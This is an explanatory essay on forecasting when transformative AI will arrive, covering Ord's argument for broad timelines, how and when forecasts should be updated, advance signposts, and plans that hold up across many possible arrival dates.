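Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to understand the question better. Many of those people have wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

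Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an interview with Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

A forecast that gives only a single year leaves out most of this uncertainty. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and finds a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord writes that most people also treat a named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster once it passes. He suggests telling the general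 public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

But a broad forecast can hide a failure to update, because hardly any news contradicts a range from three years to a century. Suppose a forecaster gives automation a 20% chance within five years, and then METR reports that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If that report is three times as likely when automation is less than five years away as when it is further off, the forecaster should now give 43%. The forecast is broad both before and after this update, so readers can't tell from its width whether the forecaster has taken the report into account.

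Expert disagreement can also be out of date. A forecaster who still gives full weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey is averaging in the views of people who had not seen METR's assessment. Ord's argument supports a wide range of dates, but he warns that uncertainty does not justify believing whichever date is convenient. The probabilities within that range still have to change with the evidence.

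### When should a forecast move?

A consistent forecaster can't expect their revisions to go in a particular direction on average. Anyone who thinks next month's evidence will probably make their predicted date earlier, with no offsetting chance of a larger delay, should choose an earlier date today. The newsletter thezvi made a similar complaint about the revisions that followed METR's report, saying many were months overdue.

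A large revision is reasonable if the evidence is strong enough. Going from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. The forecaster should be able to explain why the new evidence was six times as likely if the event is coming soon as if it isn't.

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is overconfident. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that METR reported about a 4% chance, and events with that chance should happen about once in every 25 forecasts. If four or more out of 25 happened, overconfidence would be a much better explanation than chance, because independent, well-calibrated forecasts would produce that result less than 2% of the time.

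Frequent swings are another warning sign. If a forecaster squares each change in a probability and adds up the squares until the question is settled, the total should average p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the average should be 0.25. A forecast that goes from 50% to 80%, to 20%, back to 80% and finally to 100% has a total of 0.85. A single forecast could reach that total by chance, but someone whose forecasts usually swing this much is overreacting to news.

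The reason for a revision matters as well as its size. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because AI had improved faster than expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave later dates than the forecast before it, largely because of new assumptions. When a change of assumptions moves a date by three to five years, the previous forecast probably allowed too little for errors in the model itself.

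Wiblin's revision in July is easier to check, because he compared each piece of evidence with what he had expected. Five pieces made him expect AGI sooner, including rapid revenue growth and the arrival of useful agents about a year early. AI's poor performance at messy tasks made him expect it later. He found the time horizon's doubling every four months impressive, but he had already expected it, so it didn't change his dates. Overall, he moved his forecast about a year earlier.

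He also corrected his January suggestion that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more compute on each question. That would have made further progress increasingly expensive. Redwood Research later found that the cost of successful AI work had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as tasks got longer.

This approach also lets forecasters revise one item of evidence and keep the rest of their reasoning. Wiblin did not think that the jump at Claude Mythos Preview had started a permanently faster pace, because its successor had returned to the old one. He thought the model's unusual size might explain the jump, and expected similar ones every year or two, when companies train a new largest model. But he said it would be "a big deal" if Anthropic's next release showed progress speeding up again. METR's assessment, which included newer models, then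 pointed to a lasting speed-up, so this item on Wiblin's list has to change.

### Signposts chosen in advance

A signpost is an observation that a forecaster decides beforehand to treat as evidence. Choosing it early prevents the forecaster from explaining away an unwelcome result or exaggerating a welcome one. Writing down how far each possible result would move the forecast also helps.

In the worked example, the chance of an explosion is 63%. The forecaster might watch for three successive doublings of software efficiency, each faster than the last, while the stock of chips stays fixed. If this has a 60% chance of appearing within the period when λ is larger than β, and a 15% chance otherwise, then seeing it raises the probability of an explosion to 87%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 44%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must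 equal the original 63%.

If improvements are large and rare, however, a signpost based on speed will appear very late, so forecasters also need signposts that show whether the obstacles to automation are disappearing.

| Signpost | Situation in 2026 | Result that should bring the date forward |
|---|---|---|
| AI's choice of research direction when the researcher believed they had chosen well | AI's idea was better 20% of the time | AI's idea is better more than half the time |
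| Businesses run by AI | Losing money | Profits in competition with human managers |
| Newer agents on older, messy research tasks | No published comparison | Gains as fast as on benchmarks |

The 20% figure Wiblin reports from Anthropic's experiment is a better test of research taste than the 64% figure, which covers cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. An AI system judged which direction was better, so people should check a sample of its judgments before anyone relies on the result. Wiblin would treat profitable AI-run shops as strong evidence that AI is close to doing whole jobs. A failure would be less informative, because a café can also lose money due to high rent or strong competition.

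### Decisions that hold up across many dates

Planners call uncertainty deep when people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, so planners who wait for agreement risk having time only for hasty responses. They can instead look for decisions that work acceptably over a wide range of arrival dates.

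Suppose a government can spend its AI safety budget on a crash programme, training new researchers, or both. The table gives the benefit of each plan on a scale from 0 to 100. Doing both scores higher than the average of the other two plans because the first part of each programme does the most good.

| Plan | Automation comes early | Automation comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 80 | 20 |
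| Training | 0 | 100 |
| Mixture | 50 | 70 |

The mixture has the highest expected benefit if the probability of early automation is between 38% and 62%, so officials who disagree about the probability within that range can still agree on the plan. The mixture also never falls more than 30 points short of the best choice, whereas each of the other choices can fall 80 points short.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A commenter on his essay gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, which would cut the value to about half if the book were useless after that. Writing the book is the better choice on either forecast if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable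 as the author's next-best project, assuming that project would have its effect immediately.

The commenter still thinks most people should concentrate on early dates, because early automation is more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI takes longer. Ord agrees that the world as a whole should prepare more for early dates, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more. He also points out that plans built around today's companies and governments become less reliable with time. According to thezvi, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

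Slow responses need an early trigger. Li and colleagues calculate that, for twofold improvements and a λ − β of 0.39, a response that takes 12 months must begin while the software's expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their example starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance, even though the explosion is on average 19 months away. A trigger based on the current doubling time would also work for people who disagree about the explosion's calendar date.

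Some policies depend heavily on an uncertain number. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves a growing share of its automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. At their central value for r, 1.39, growth becomes exponential instead of explosive if that share reaches 47% when the software is ten times as good as at the start, and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. At the top of the published range for r, the shares would have to be 70% and 97%. A company that set these percentages in advance using the central estimate could still cause an explosion if r were higher. If it moved researchers whenever doubling times fell below an agreed limit, it would not need to know r, but it would need a reliable measure of how fast its software was improving.
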